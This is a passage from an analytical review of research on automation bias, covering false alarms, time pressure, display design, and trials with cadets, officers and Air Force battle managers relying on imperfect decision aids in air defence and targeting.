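Students with the miss-prone aid acted on its alerts at once, since those were always right, and watched the gauge the rest of the time. They missed only 5% of the failures the aid didn't announce. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took more than four times as long to react to a true alert, apparently because they stopped to check the gauge. Psychologists call this loss of faith in alerts the "cry wolf" effect. These students still accepted 35% of the false alerts.

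False alarms also made students less willing to rely on the aid when it was silent. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge until the aid gave an alert. But their joystick tracking was poor even before an alert sounded, which suggests they were looking at the gauge anyway. Dixon and colleagues think false alarms may damage overall trust in an aid because people notice them immediately, whereas a miss can go unnoticed.

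A more charitable explanation is that students may have glanced at the gauge early because they would nearly always need the reading soon afterwards, as the aid gave an alert in 72 of the 80 trials. The researchers doubted this because early glances should have made responses faster, but the responses were slower.

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had tracked the eyes of pilots flying simulated drones, some of whom had aids that were also 60% reliable. There too, frequent false alarms led the pilots to look more at the data behind the alerts and less at their other tasks.

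False alarms may not always be a worse fault than misses. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) found that air traffic controllers did somewhat worse with a miss-prone aid than with one prone to false alarms. The trend was slight and statistically marginal, but it came from professionals doing something close to their own job. The damage probably depends on how hard it is to check an alert and how much other work is waiting.

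Working alone, the students had a d′ of 3.03, which corresponds to roughly 93% correct, so an aid that is right 60% of the time is much less accurate than they were. They scored lower with either imperfect aid than with no aid. A combat system that is more accurate than its operators creates a different problem, because ignoring it does more harm.

### A label or the evidence behind it

An aid can display data ("no IFF reply, 385 knots, climbing"), a classification ("hostile"), or a recommended action ("engage"). Each step from data to recommendation saves the officer time but removes some of the evidence that could expose a mistake.

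An aid's label comes early and influences how the officer reads later evidence. It replaces the first guess that guided officers' checks in Liebhaber and Feher's studies. Suppose a friendly jet is returning to its carrier with a broken radio, and an aid wrongly labels it hostile. The officer sees the jet descend and hears no answer to a warning. Both observations fit an attack, so each seems to confirm the label. But a jet landing without a radio would also descend and fail to answer, so neither observation does much to show whose it is.

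The officer may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a missing IFF reply is four times as likely from an enemy as from a friend, and the software labels the track hostile for that reason alone. An officer who sees both the label and the missing reply might treat them as two separate warnings and multiply the odds that the track is hostile by 16 instead of four.

*Status or Recommendation* (Crocoll and Coury, 1990) compared decision aids that give information with aids that recommend an answer. Participants in a simulated air-defence task identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. One group had an aid that gave status information about the target, another had one that gave a recommendation, and a third had both. All three aids helped about equally while they were reliable. When the aid was wrong, people who had only the recommendation did much worse than people who had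 only the status information.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman refined this result in 2007, in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Eighteen people matched enemy units with friendly ones that could engage them, using aids that were right 80% or 60% of the time. With the 80% aids, wrong output reduced accuracy more when the aid recommended decisions than when it only organised information. With the 60% aids, wrong output reduced accuracy in both cases. So the advantage of status information appeared with the more reliable aids but is not universal.

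The 100-track example shows why a bare verdict wastes the crew's knowledge. Suppose that the crew and the aid base their judgements on independent evidence, and that each keeps its rates of misses and false alarms equal:

| How the crew uses the aid | Errors in 100 tracks |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 20 |
| Always follows its label | 5 |
| Sees only its label and combines that with its own evidence as well as possible | about 4.5 |
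| Sees how strong the aid's evidence is and combines everything as well as possible | about 3.2 |

A crew that sees only the label "threat" or "harmless" can make about half an error fewer per 100 tracks than the aid alone. If the display also distinguishes confident labels from doubtful ones, the crew can make nearly two fewer. These are upper limits, because nobody does such calculations in a few seconds and an aid's evidence usually overlaps with the crew's. Still, they suggest that much of a person's value as a check depends on what the display shows. But reading more evidence takes time, which the crew may not have during an attack.

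### When it makes sense to check less

People tend to check a reliable aid less, and up to a point they should. If a full check of one track takes eight seconds and always reveals the truth, checking 100 tracks takes 800 seconds. With an aid that is 80% accurate, those checks find 20 errors, an average of one every 40 seconds. At 95% accuracy they find one every 160 seconds, and at 99% only one in the full 800 seconds. As accuracy rises, a crew with other work to do should at some point stop checking every track.

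Real checks are also fallible. If the 80% crew overruled the 95% aid whenever they disagreed, errors would rise from 5 back to 20. The crew should overrule the aid only when its own evidence is more than 19 times as likely if the aid is wrong as if it is right. An order to "exercise independent judgement" could therefore worsen performance if officers took it to mean trusting their own view as much as the machine's.

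An accurate aid rarely makes errors, and people often miss rare events even when they are looking for them. An officer who has confirmed 99 correct labels may look at the hundredth without really reading it. Kahn and colleagues give an example from driving. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, and praised how well it worked. He also admitted that he had driven past exits while absorbed in emails and calls. He knew the system required supervision, but after a long run of good performance he supervised it less.

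An aid with high average accuracy can also be weak in particular situations. An aid that is 99% accurate on 90 ordinary tracks and 59% accurate on ten unusual ones will be about 95% accurate overall. About four of its five errors will be among the ten unusual tracks, which an officer could check in 80 seconds. So it can be reasonable to leave the ordinary tracks alone and examine the unusual ones closely, as long as the officer knows which tracks are unusual for the software. These may not look unusual to a person, since a common aircraft with an expired code looks normal out of the window.

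Trust that was justified in one setting can carry over to another. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who had first used a more capable automated system then trusted other, possibly less capable systems just as much. Air-defence crews could make a similar mistake with a single system. A crew that has seen the software identify ballistic missiles correctly for weeks might trust it equally to identify aircraft, which are much harder to tell apart.

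Most of these experiments used simple warning systems and are decades old, but later research on artificial intelligence suggests similar conclusions. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Conti, 2026), a review of that research, finds that explanations from an AI system may make people more willing to accept the system but often fail to make their decisions more accurate or reduce automation bias. People who put more effort into checking were less likely to accept the AI's wrong recommendations. An explanation could even make matters worse if the user relies on it instead of checking.

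### What never reaches the screen

An officer can check a label only if the track is on the display, and aids that filter or rank tracks affect which ones appear. In the 100-track example, the aid flags 23 tracks, of which 19 are real threats and four are harmless. If the display shows only those 23, a careful crew can correct the four false alarms but cannot find the one missed threat among the 77 hidden tracks.

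Ranking has the same effect when time is short, because the order of the list determines which tracks the crew examines. If the crew can work through only 15 of the 23 flagged tracks, it will leave at least four real threats unexamined, however well it judges the 15.

In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) distinguishes the "triage trap" from automation bias. Talbert is a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who writes mainly about choosing targets to attack. In automation bias, as Talbert describes it, a commander sees several possible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. In the triage trap, the system presents only one target, so the commander is left to approve it rather than choose among options. Talbert argues that even a commander who is sceptical of the recommendation may never learn what the alternatives were.

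The distinction fits the definition of weak automation bias quite well, since that definition requires contrary evidence to be easy to reach. If the software has hidden the evidence, the operator's failure to consult it isn't bias, and whoever set the filter is responsible. In practice the distinction is less clear, because many displays let an operator call up hidden tracks with a few button presses. It's debatable whether evidence that takes 20 seconds to find is easy to reach during an attack.

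Talbert's evidence comes from a training exercise rather than a controlled experiment, and Talbert presents it as an illustration, not proof. An AI system monitoring hotel cameras failed to recognise a role-player who left by a side exit, and it gave that camera's feed a lower priority than others with more confident matches. An analyst rewound the footage and found the person only because a different sensor suggested that someone had left.

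Some firmer support comes from St. John's experiment, in which a list of suggested responses influenced naval officers' orders. If a list can influence experienced officers who know that other options exist, it should have at least as much effect when they are unaware of those options.

Some filtering is unavoidable, because urgent tracks would be hard to find on a display that gave every track equal prominence. Talbert accepts that in missile defence, where seconds decide whether people survive, machines may have to act faster than humans can and some safeguards must give way. So when a ship is attacked, the people who wrote the filter's rules have usually decided beforehand what the crew will see.

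## Does time pressure make people follow the aid more?

An officer with eight seconds to judge a track can save time by accepting the aid's label without checking it, or by ignoring the label and acting on a first impression. If officers accept the label unchecked, time pressure should increase both reliance on the aid and commission errors. If they act on first impressions, it should reduce reliance, and most of the errors will be their own. People who are short of time tend to use one cue and drop the rest, and that cue could be either the label or the first impression.

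### Experiments in which reliance rose

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, asked people to detect targets in a simulated drone task with a diagnostic aid, and varied the time available and the aid's reliability. People with less time depended on the aid more, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

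A related experiment by Rice and Keller suggests what caused the improvement. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, people with enough time tended to overrule a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone, while people under time pressure complied with the aid and did at least as well as it would have alone. The follow-up found this benefit only when the target was hard to find.

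People who learn to follow an aid under time pressure can keep doing so when the pressure is gone. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students completed two sessions with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Those who had learned to comply under time pressure in the first session kept complying in the second, even when they had time to overrule the aid. This worked well for them because the aid was so accurate. A crew that trains only on fast drills might likewise stop checking labels on a quiet patrol, even though it has time to check.

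In *Effects of Time Pressure*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues counted how often people asked software for help. Sixteen people, mostly from MIT, had five minutes to match missiles to planned strike missions. They could do it by hand or use an automatic matcher, whose plans broke no rules but were usually not the best available. In the high-pressure version, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to redo the plan. The odds of using the matcher more often were twice as high in that version (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Neither the order of people's actions nor their scores changed significantly.

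The extra calls are weak evidence of greater reliance, because the high-pressure version required people to plan twice. Someone who always called the software once per plan would have called it twice. Several participants said afterwards that they should have used it after the new orders but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. This matches the second prediction, although people usually count the study in favour of the first. The best performer under pressure trusted the software, called it, and then improved its plan by hand.

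### Experiments in which it did not

Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to search X-ray images of luggage. Some worked unaided, some had a highly reliable aid and some had a less reliable one. When the aid gave its advice before people looked, time pressure hurt performance with or without the aid. When the advice came after they had looked, time pressure hurt only the people without an aid. Neither experiment found the benefit of time pressure that Rice and Keller had reported, and person and aid together mostly did worse than the aid alone. These results don't show whether time pressure made people follow the aid more, though, because performance can suffer when people ignore the aid or when they search less well themselves.

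A second luggage experiment, reported in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), also recorded how people searched. Its 45 participants had 5 or 10 seconds to uncover each image piece by piece with a mouse. In half of the trials, they first saw the result from an aid that was right 85% of the time. Accuracy was 90.4% with the longer limit and 83.7% with the shorter one, mainly because participants missed more weapons when they had less time. They also searched less of the bags without weapons. But no measure showed that they relied more on the aid.

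Participants had little reason to follow the aid, since they got 88.3% right without it and 86.3% with it. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect of time pressure, because each time group had only about twenty people.

Shaw and Nave, in *Tri-System Theory of Cognition*, tested 485 people on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. A chatbot was available throughout, and the researchers had set it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others. About half of the participants had 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest had no limit. This is what people did with the chatbot:

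| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed its advice when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed its advice when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |

In Shaw and Nave's study, people under time pressure followed the chatbot less. They followed its good advice less often by a larger margin than its bad advice, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the decline may come from people who consulted the chatbot and then ran out of time, because Shaw and Nave counted that as a wrong answer.

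*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, cites another study with a similar result, in which people were more likely to give up their first decision and accept an AI's recommendation when they had more time.

### Following more often and following wrongly more often

A change in how often people follow an aid does not show whether they follow its mistakes more often. Suppose that an aid labels 90 of 100 tracks correctly, and that an officer who rejects a label always chooses the opposite one. The table compares an unhurried officer with two hurried ones.

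| Officer | Right labels followed, of 90 | Wrong labels followed, of 10 | All labels followed | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 72 | 2 | 74 | 20 |
| Hurried, leans on the aid | 81 | 5 | 86 | 14 |
| Hurried, acts on first impressions | 54 | 4 | 58 | 40 |

The hurried officer who relies on the aid follows more than twice as many wrong labels as the unhurried officer, but makes fewer errors overall. The hurried officer who acts on first impressions follows the aid least, but still agrees with twice as many wrong labels as the unhurried officer, because a hasty impression sometimes matches a wrong label by chance.

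With a less accurate aid, relying on it more does harm. If the aid is right on only 60 tracks and the officers accept right and wrong labels at the same rates as before, the unhurried officer still makes 20 errors, but the one who relies more on the aid makes 26. At these rates, the two officers do equally well when the aid is right 75% of the time. Rice and colleagues found this kind of reversal between their reliable and unreliable aids.

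Time pressure may also make people worse at telling good advice from bad. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice on managing uncrewed vehicles. With 12 seconds, people were less accurate and reported a higher workload.

### People who answer before they see the advice

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. After answering, people saw the verdict of a simulated face-recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their answer. Recording the first answer let the researchers tell whether the aid had changed someone's mind.

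They changed 17.7% of their answers after two seconds with the faces and 14.8% after ten, but their willingness to yield to the system seems to have hardly changed. Their first answers were worse in the two-second condition, at about 63% correct compared with 68%, so the system contradicted them more often. For every 100 wrong first answers, they made about 48 changes in the two-second condition and 46 in the ten-second one. Hua and colleagues also note that hurried people had more opportunity to change their answers.

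When the system was wrong, people's accuracy fell by 44% from first to final answer with a two-second limit and by 31% with a ten-second limit. The difference was not significant, but the system made only two errors under each time limit, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Even with the two-second limit, people's final answers were 77.6% correct, below the 92.3% they would have reached by always agreeing with the system.

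In the other experiment, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, 2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They did this alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown. The AI was highly accurate on only about half of the images. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level a certain DNA test requires.

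Wrong AI advice overturned a correct first judgement in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and in 19 of 280 without it. By this measure, time pressure did not make the experts follow wrong advice more often.

The 280 cases include many in which this error was impossible, because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. If time pressure left fewer correct judgements to overturn, the same 19 cases would represent a higher rate. Some experts might also have changed their estimates without the AI, because they were seeing the images again after two weeks. No group made the second round of estimates unaided, so we can't tell how many would have.

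Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far each final estimate had moved towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (advice ignored) to 1 (advice fully adopted). The average weight given to the advice rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it. If an expert first says 20% and then sees an AI estimate of 30%, a weight of 0.49 gives a final answer of 24.9% and a weight of 0.55 gives 25.5%. The two answers fall on different sides of the 25% line only because this example is so close to it. In most cases such a small shift would leave the verdict unchanged, which may be why reliance could rise without more judgements being overturned.

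When wrong advice did mislead the experts, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as more severe bias under time pressure. The difference could well be due to chance, because there were 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied by nearly 20 points from case to case.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Stuck on Suggestions* to separate the weight experts gave the AI's estimate from the weight they gave their own. Under the countdown, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the weight on their own fell from 0.57 to 0.50, so they still favoured their own judgement slightly. Moving about halfway towards independent advice is generally reasonable, though less so when the AI is often far off.

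### What could reconcile the results

Much of the disagreement could be explained if people in a hurry tend to choose whichever answer takes the least time to reach. In the face-matching task, the pictures had already disappeared, and reading the system's verdict took a moment. Shaw and Nave's participants had to open a chatbot and read its reply when they already had a tempting answer in mind. The strike planners had to remember that the matcher existed. On a combat display, the label usually sits beside the track, so it is among the quickest cues to read. Time pressure therefore seems likely to make officers rely more on labels and less on help that they have to open a menu to find.

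It also matters whether people see the advice before or after making their own judgement. In Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiments, the aid protected people from the effects of time pressure only when its advice came after their own judgement. Perhaps people who have already made a judgement know how unsure they are, and can defer to the aid when they are least sure. The face-matching data fit this idea. When the system was wrong, people switched to its answer after 33% of their guesses but only 7% of the answers they had called definite. But making a judgement first takes time. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* cites an experiment in which hurried people responded faster, with about the same accuracy, when the AI's recommendation came first. Air-defence software that automatically identifies tracks also normally shows its label first.

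How much a person should rely on an aid depends on how accurate it is compared with the person working alone, and time pressure changes that comparison. Suppose an aid is right 75% of the time, and an officer, judging from independent evidence, is right 80% of the time when unhurried and 65% when hurried. When they disagree, the aid has a 43% chance of being right if the officer is unhurried and a 62% chance if the officer is hurried. The officer should therefore overrule the aid when there is time to look properly and defer to it when there isn't. Relying on the aid more under time pressure is not in itself automation bias.

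Rieger and colleagues explain their null result partly along these lines. Earlier studies had used much harsher time limits, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. In Rieger and colleagues' study, the aid was only moderately reliable and the task was not very difficult. A later experiment fits that explanation. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey gave people a highly reliable aid for a simulated medical search. Time pressure made people search less but did not harm their performance, although they still did worse than the aid alone.

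The effect of competing tasks on reliance is less clear. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) argues that other tasks use up the attention a person needs to decide whether to trust an aid, so the decision becomes intuitive. But a person deciding intuitively could either trust the aid or distrust it, and most of these experiments gave people one task at a time. One exception is *The Effects of System Reliability and Task Uncertainty*, by Liu, Jaramillo and Vincenzi, in which drone operators had to correct an automated system's identifications within five seconds while doing three other tasks, which is closer to the workload of a busy watch. The experiment varied the aid's reliability and the uncertainty of the task but not the time limit, so it cannot isolate the effect of time pressure.

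### One deadline and many tracks

In nearly all of these experiments, each item has its own countdown, so a slow decision on one doesn't reduce the time for the next. It would in a saturation attack, where all the tracks share the same limited time. Rosbach and colleagues raise a similar objection to their own study, because pathologists feel pressure from the number of specimens waiting rather than from a time limit on each one.

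When an officer has to divide limited time among several tracks, they may have to rely on the aid more even if their trust in it has not changed. Suppose an officer has 61 seconds to deal with eight missiles, and a proper check of each track takes 15. The officer can check four tracks and must either accept the aid's labels for the other four or guess. If one label is wrong and the officer chooses which tracks to check at random, there is a 50% chance that the mislabeled track goes unchecked. An experimenter who counted only how often the officer followed the aid would see a sharp rise in reliance. It would be more useful to measure whether the officer checked the right four tracks.

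The effect of running out of time also depends on the setting. The 2021 luggage experiment counted no answer as "no weapon". With Patriot, if the operator doesn't respond in time, the system holds fire in semi-automatic mode but fires in automatic mode, so laboratory compliance rates do not transfer directly to either mode.

No lives depended on the answers in these studies, and it is uncertain how the results would differ if they had. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people took longer to decide when more depended on the outcome, an option an air-defence officer does not have. They also tended to defer more to wrong AI advice, although this difference was not significant. Longer deliberation generally went with better resistance to wrong advice, but this benefit seemed to weaken when the stakes were high.

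The volunteers were also mostly students or members of the public. The pathologists were the main exception, and those with more years of practice relied on the AI less.

A simulated ship task is somewhat closer to sorting several tracks. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues asked people to manoeuvre among six other ships and identify the hostile one, while an imperfect aid highlighted the most likely one. People often complied with the aid, and it made them faster and more accurate. But only one ship was hostile, so the task was done once they found it, whereas an officer who has correctly identified one missile among eight tracks still has seven to judge.

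## Are military officers less prone to automation bias?

Most participants in the time-pressure experiments had never had to decide whether an aircraft was hostile. Officers might rely on aids more sensibly, because they train for such decisions and expect to face them. But they might also rely on aids too much, because they are under pressure to decide quickly and may not know enough about software to see where it fails. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) sets out both arguments and tests them on cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

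### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, 236 cadets sorted pictures of aircraft into friendly and enemy by wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. They started with five untimed practice rounds with immediate feedback. In the ten rounds that followed, they had either 10 or 7 seconds for each picture. The first five of these were easier, while in some of the later ones an obstruction completely hid one of the three features.

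In eight of the nine conditions, a cadet gave a first answer, received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst, and could then change the answer or keep it. In the ninth, the cadet received no advice and the first answer stood. The survey described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still being tested and trained. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so it was right about half the time regardless of how the adviser was described.

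For comparison, Kahn and colleagues used an identical 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, selecting the 702 people who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked for automation bias only in the five easier rounds, where a person could check the AI's answer against the picture.

Cadets changed their answer to match wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier trials with AI advice, and the young civilians did so in 9.0%. These percentages count trials in which the advice was right as well as those in which it was wrong. The paper also reports 8.3% and 18.2%, from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and background in AI. These figures are about twice as high mainly because the model uses only trials in which the advice was wrong.

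| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Trials with wrong advice, if half were wrong | about 258 | about 796 |
| Changes to the AI's wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of trials with wrong advice | about 8% | about 18% |

The larger figures are the better guide to what happens when an aid is wrong. But they include some trials in which the advice could do no harm, because the person's first answer was already wrong and the AI agreed with it. If first answers were as accurate as they were during practice (77% for cadets and 52% for civilians), cadets gave up a right answer in about 10% of the trials where that was possible, and civilians in about 35%. The 10% and 35% are rough estimates, because accuracy may have been different in the timed rounds.

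By any of these measures, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. The evidence is weaker than the total of 516 trials suggests, though, because it rests on 20 changed answers among the cadets, some of which may have come from the same person. The difference is still statistically significant in the model, which accounts for repeated answers from the same person.

### The 44% who seemed to reject good advice

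Kahn and colleagues also report very high algorithm aversion, with cadets rejecting correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. They conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice, and that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not reduce their algorithm aversion.

The count almost certainly includes people who agreed with the AI from the start. About 258 of the cadets' trials had correct advice, and the paper classes 229 of them (89%) as aversion. But a person can reject correct advice only after giving a wrong first answer. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong at least 89% of the time. Yet these were the easier rounds of a task on which the cadets had scored 77% in practice.

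The likely cause is that the researchers defined following advice as switching to the adviser's answer. Participants who were right from the start had nothing to switch to, so they seem to have been counted as rejecting the advice. The paper describes a filter for cases in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but its totals are about what one would expect if all the easier trials with AI advice were included.

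If the cadets' first answers were 77% accurate, they could have rejected correct advice in only about 59 trials. They switched to the right answer in about 29 of those, so they may have rejected correct advice in about half. This estimate is uncertain, because a slightly uneven split between right and wrong advice would change the 29 considerably. The true rate of aversion could be substantial, but the published percentages do not measure it.

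Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate participants' distrust of the AI from confidence in their own answers. Their historical example of aversion is also doubtful. They write that the Vincennes crew rejected a correct identification from Aegis, but Aegis never made that identification.

### Why the cadets did better

Skill at the task, rather than better judgement about AI, is an obvious alternative explanation for the difference. The civilians scored 52% during practice, about what they would have got by guessing between the two possible answers, so they may have had little to lose by taking the AI's advice.

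Suppose civilians and cadets both believe that an adviser is right 70% of the time and that its errors are independent of their own. When the adviser contradicts them, a civilian who is right 52% of the time should switch to its answer, and a cadet who is right 77% of the time should not. The civilian would then look biased and the cadet well calibrated, even though both applied the same sensible rule.

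The gap remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, which counts against this explanation. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. Skilled people also start with more right answers that wrong advice could change, though they have more reason to keep them. These two effects could cancel out, which could explain why the model shows almost no relation between practice scores and following wrong advice.

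The civilians may also have been trying less hard. They scored at chance after being shown what to look for, which suggests inattention as much as inability. The cadets, by contrast, took part at their course director's request and for a small amount of course credit. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the description made no significant difference to the civilians. This could reflect better calibration, since the cadets could not know that the description had no bearing on the accuracy of the advice, but it could equally mean that they were more likely to have read the description.

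The cadets treated advice from the AI and from the human analyst almost the same way. The experiment may therefore have measured how readily people take advice from any source, and a cadet who is reluctant to change an answer on a machine's advice may be just as reluctant to change it on a colleague's.

Kahn and colleagues favour training as the explanation, though they say they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and the cadets scored higher than the civilians on every measure of AI background. They were also more sceptical of AI's accuracy. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while among the civilians those who agreed led by 27 percentage points. Yet neither AI background nor attitudes to AI predicted who would follow wrong advice after controlling for the other factors, so these measures do not explain why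 the cadets differed from the civilians.

The groups differed in other ways. The cadets were at an American academy and 72% were men, while the civilians came from nine countries and 43% were men. The surveys were also three years apart, and Kahn and colleagues accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI reflects the spread of AI tools in between. They rightly argue that recognising an aircraft by its wings and tail was no easier in 2025 than in 2022, but attitudes to AI advice could well have changed.

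Even if the cadets are less biased, they are not yet commanders. They judged one aircraft at a time and gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, whereas air-defence software normally shows its label first. The analysis of bias also left out the harder rounds, which most resemble a doubtful track on a radar screen. The design could not test omission errors, because the cadets had no second chance to act when no advice came.

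### A little knowledge of AI

Using the 2022 survey, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) found in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that automation bias does not simply decline as people learn about AI. People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject algorithms. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, then levelled off among those with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own competence.

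If the pattern holds for military crews, a short introduction to AI could make some of them more biased. Patriot's warrant officers, who know their system best, worried about automation bias more than other soldiers did, which is at least consistent with the high-knowledge end of the curve.

However, the survey is weaker evidence about knowledge than it appears. Two-fifths of each person's score came from experience of using AI or programming, another two-fifths from how much they had heard about AI, and only a fifth from a quiz. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both quiz questions correctly. The people with the highest scores had therefore mostly been exposed to a lot of AI, but did not necessarily know when it fails. The survey also did not assign people to learn more or less about AI, so those who had sought it out may already have differed from the rest.

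The West Point results neither confirm nor contradict the curve. The cadets' average background score was 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.25 for the young civilians, and Kahn and colleagues take this to mean that the cadets were further along the curve. But they modelled the relation between background and bias as a straight line, which could miss bias that rises with background and then levels off.

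### Officers and soldiers in service

A much larger experiment found the opposite of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which Schneier (2026) highlighted in *AI for Military Support*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of an AI system that recommends targets to attack. The participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike was likely to cause a lot of collateral damage. The aversion weakened when the system explained its recommendations.

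Some of that reluctance could be a sensible decision to require more evidence before acting. Declining a recommended strike often means only a delay, while carrying out a mistaken one can kill bystanders, so people should want more evidence as the number of bystanders grows. For a ship under missile attack, hesitating is the more dangerous error, and a crew that was as suspicious of its aid might be hit while still deciding. The personnel who hesitated over a strike might well accept the label "missile" at once.

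The effect of explanations can also be interpreted in two ways. *Black Box Warfare* concludes that they led people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. But in Conti's review of human–AI collaboration, explanations often made people more willing to accept a system without making their decisions more accurate. Reduced aversion to a system is an improvement only if people still reject its bad recommendations.

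Reports from the war in Gaza seem to contradict the experiment. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a report in the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for a targeting system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think early accounts of approvals within seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. Both the experiment and the reports could be right, since a soldier who is sceptical in a survey may still approve targets quickly if standing orders require it. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about procedures that direct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The resulting errors would come from the organisation, and testing individual officers for bias would not reveal them.

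The evidence on more senior officers is about what they say they would trust. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, most of them aged 36 to 55. Each officer read descriptions of nine AI-enabled systems used in a large war against a peer adversary and rated their trust in each from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust). The systems varied randomly in nine respects, including purpose, precision, autonomy and regulation.

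Average trust was 0.59 for systems with moderate precision, 0.62 for substantial precision and 0.70 for maximum precision. On this scale 0.5 is neutral, so the officers mildly trusted even the least precise systems. They trusted AI more for collecting intelligence (0.68) and for protection (0.66) than for strikes. They also preferred systems that left humans some control and followed international rules. An earlier paper, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), described service members as questioning the merits of working with machines in such a war.

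Officers appropriately placed more trust in more accurate systems, but the survey told them how precise each system was. A commander at sea seldom knows how accurate an aid is against the attack in progress. The survey also did not require officers to catch any mistakes. Lushenko studied AI for strategic decisions, where leaders debate whether to use force at all. He thinks the attitudes carry over to tactics, but attitudes about regulation can have little influence on an officer who has eight seconds to assess a radar track.

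### Air Force trials of current AI

Since 2025, the US Air Force has tested new AI tools with serving personnel in experiments in Las Vegas. Each Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, brings software developers together with battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports the Air Force's claim that the tools in the first sprint made planning seven times faster, with no more mistakes than people made.

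In the second sprint, tools had to match available weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the AI produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while staff using traditional methods took about 16 minutes to produce three. The AI thus produced plans at about 400 times the rate of the staff. But Claude said some of the AI's plans would not have worked. The faults were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

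The Department of War's press release, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), was more positive. It described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" and added that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasted the press release with the general's caution.

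In the third sprint, in September 2025, seven software teams worked with American, Canadian and British personnel on more complicated plans. Henley reports for the Air Force, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable. People working without AI took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable.

| Experiment | People without AI | With AI | Reported quality |
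|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, summer 2025 | Not given | About seven times faster | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH 2, July–August 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | On par with people; some plans unworkable |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | Best tool 97% viable; people 48% |
| Combined experiment, May 2026 | One task in 50–60 minutes | Five or six tasks in that time | No error rate given |

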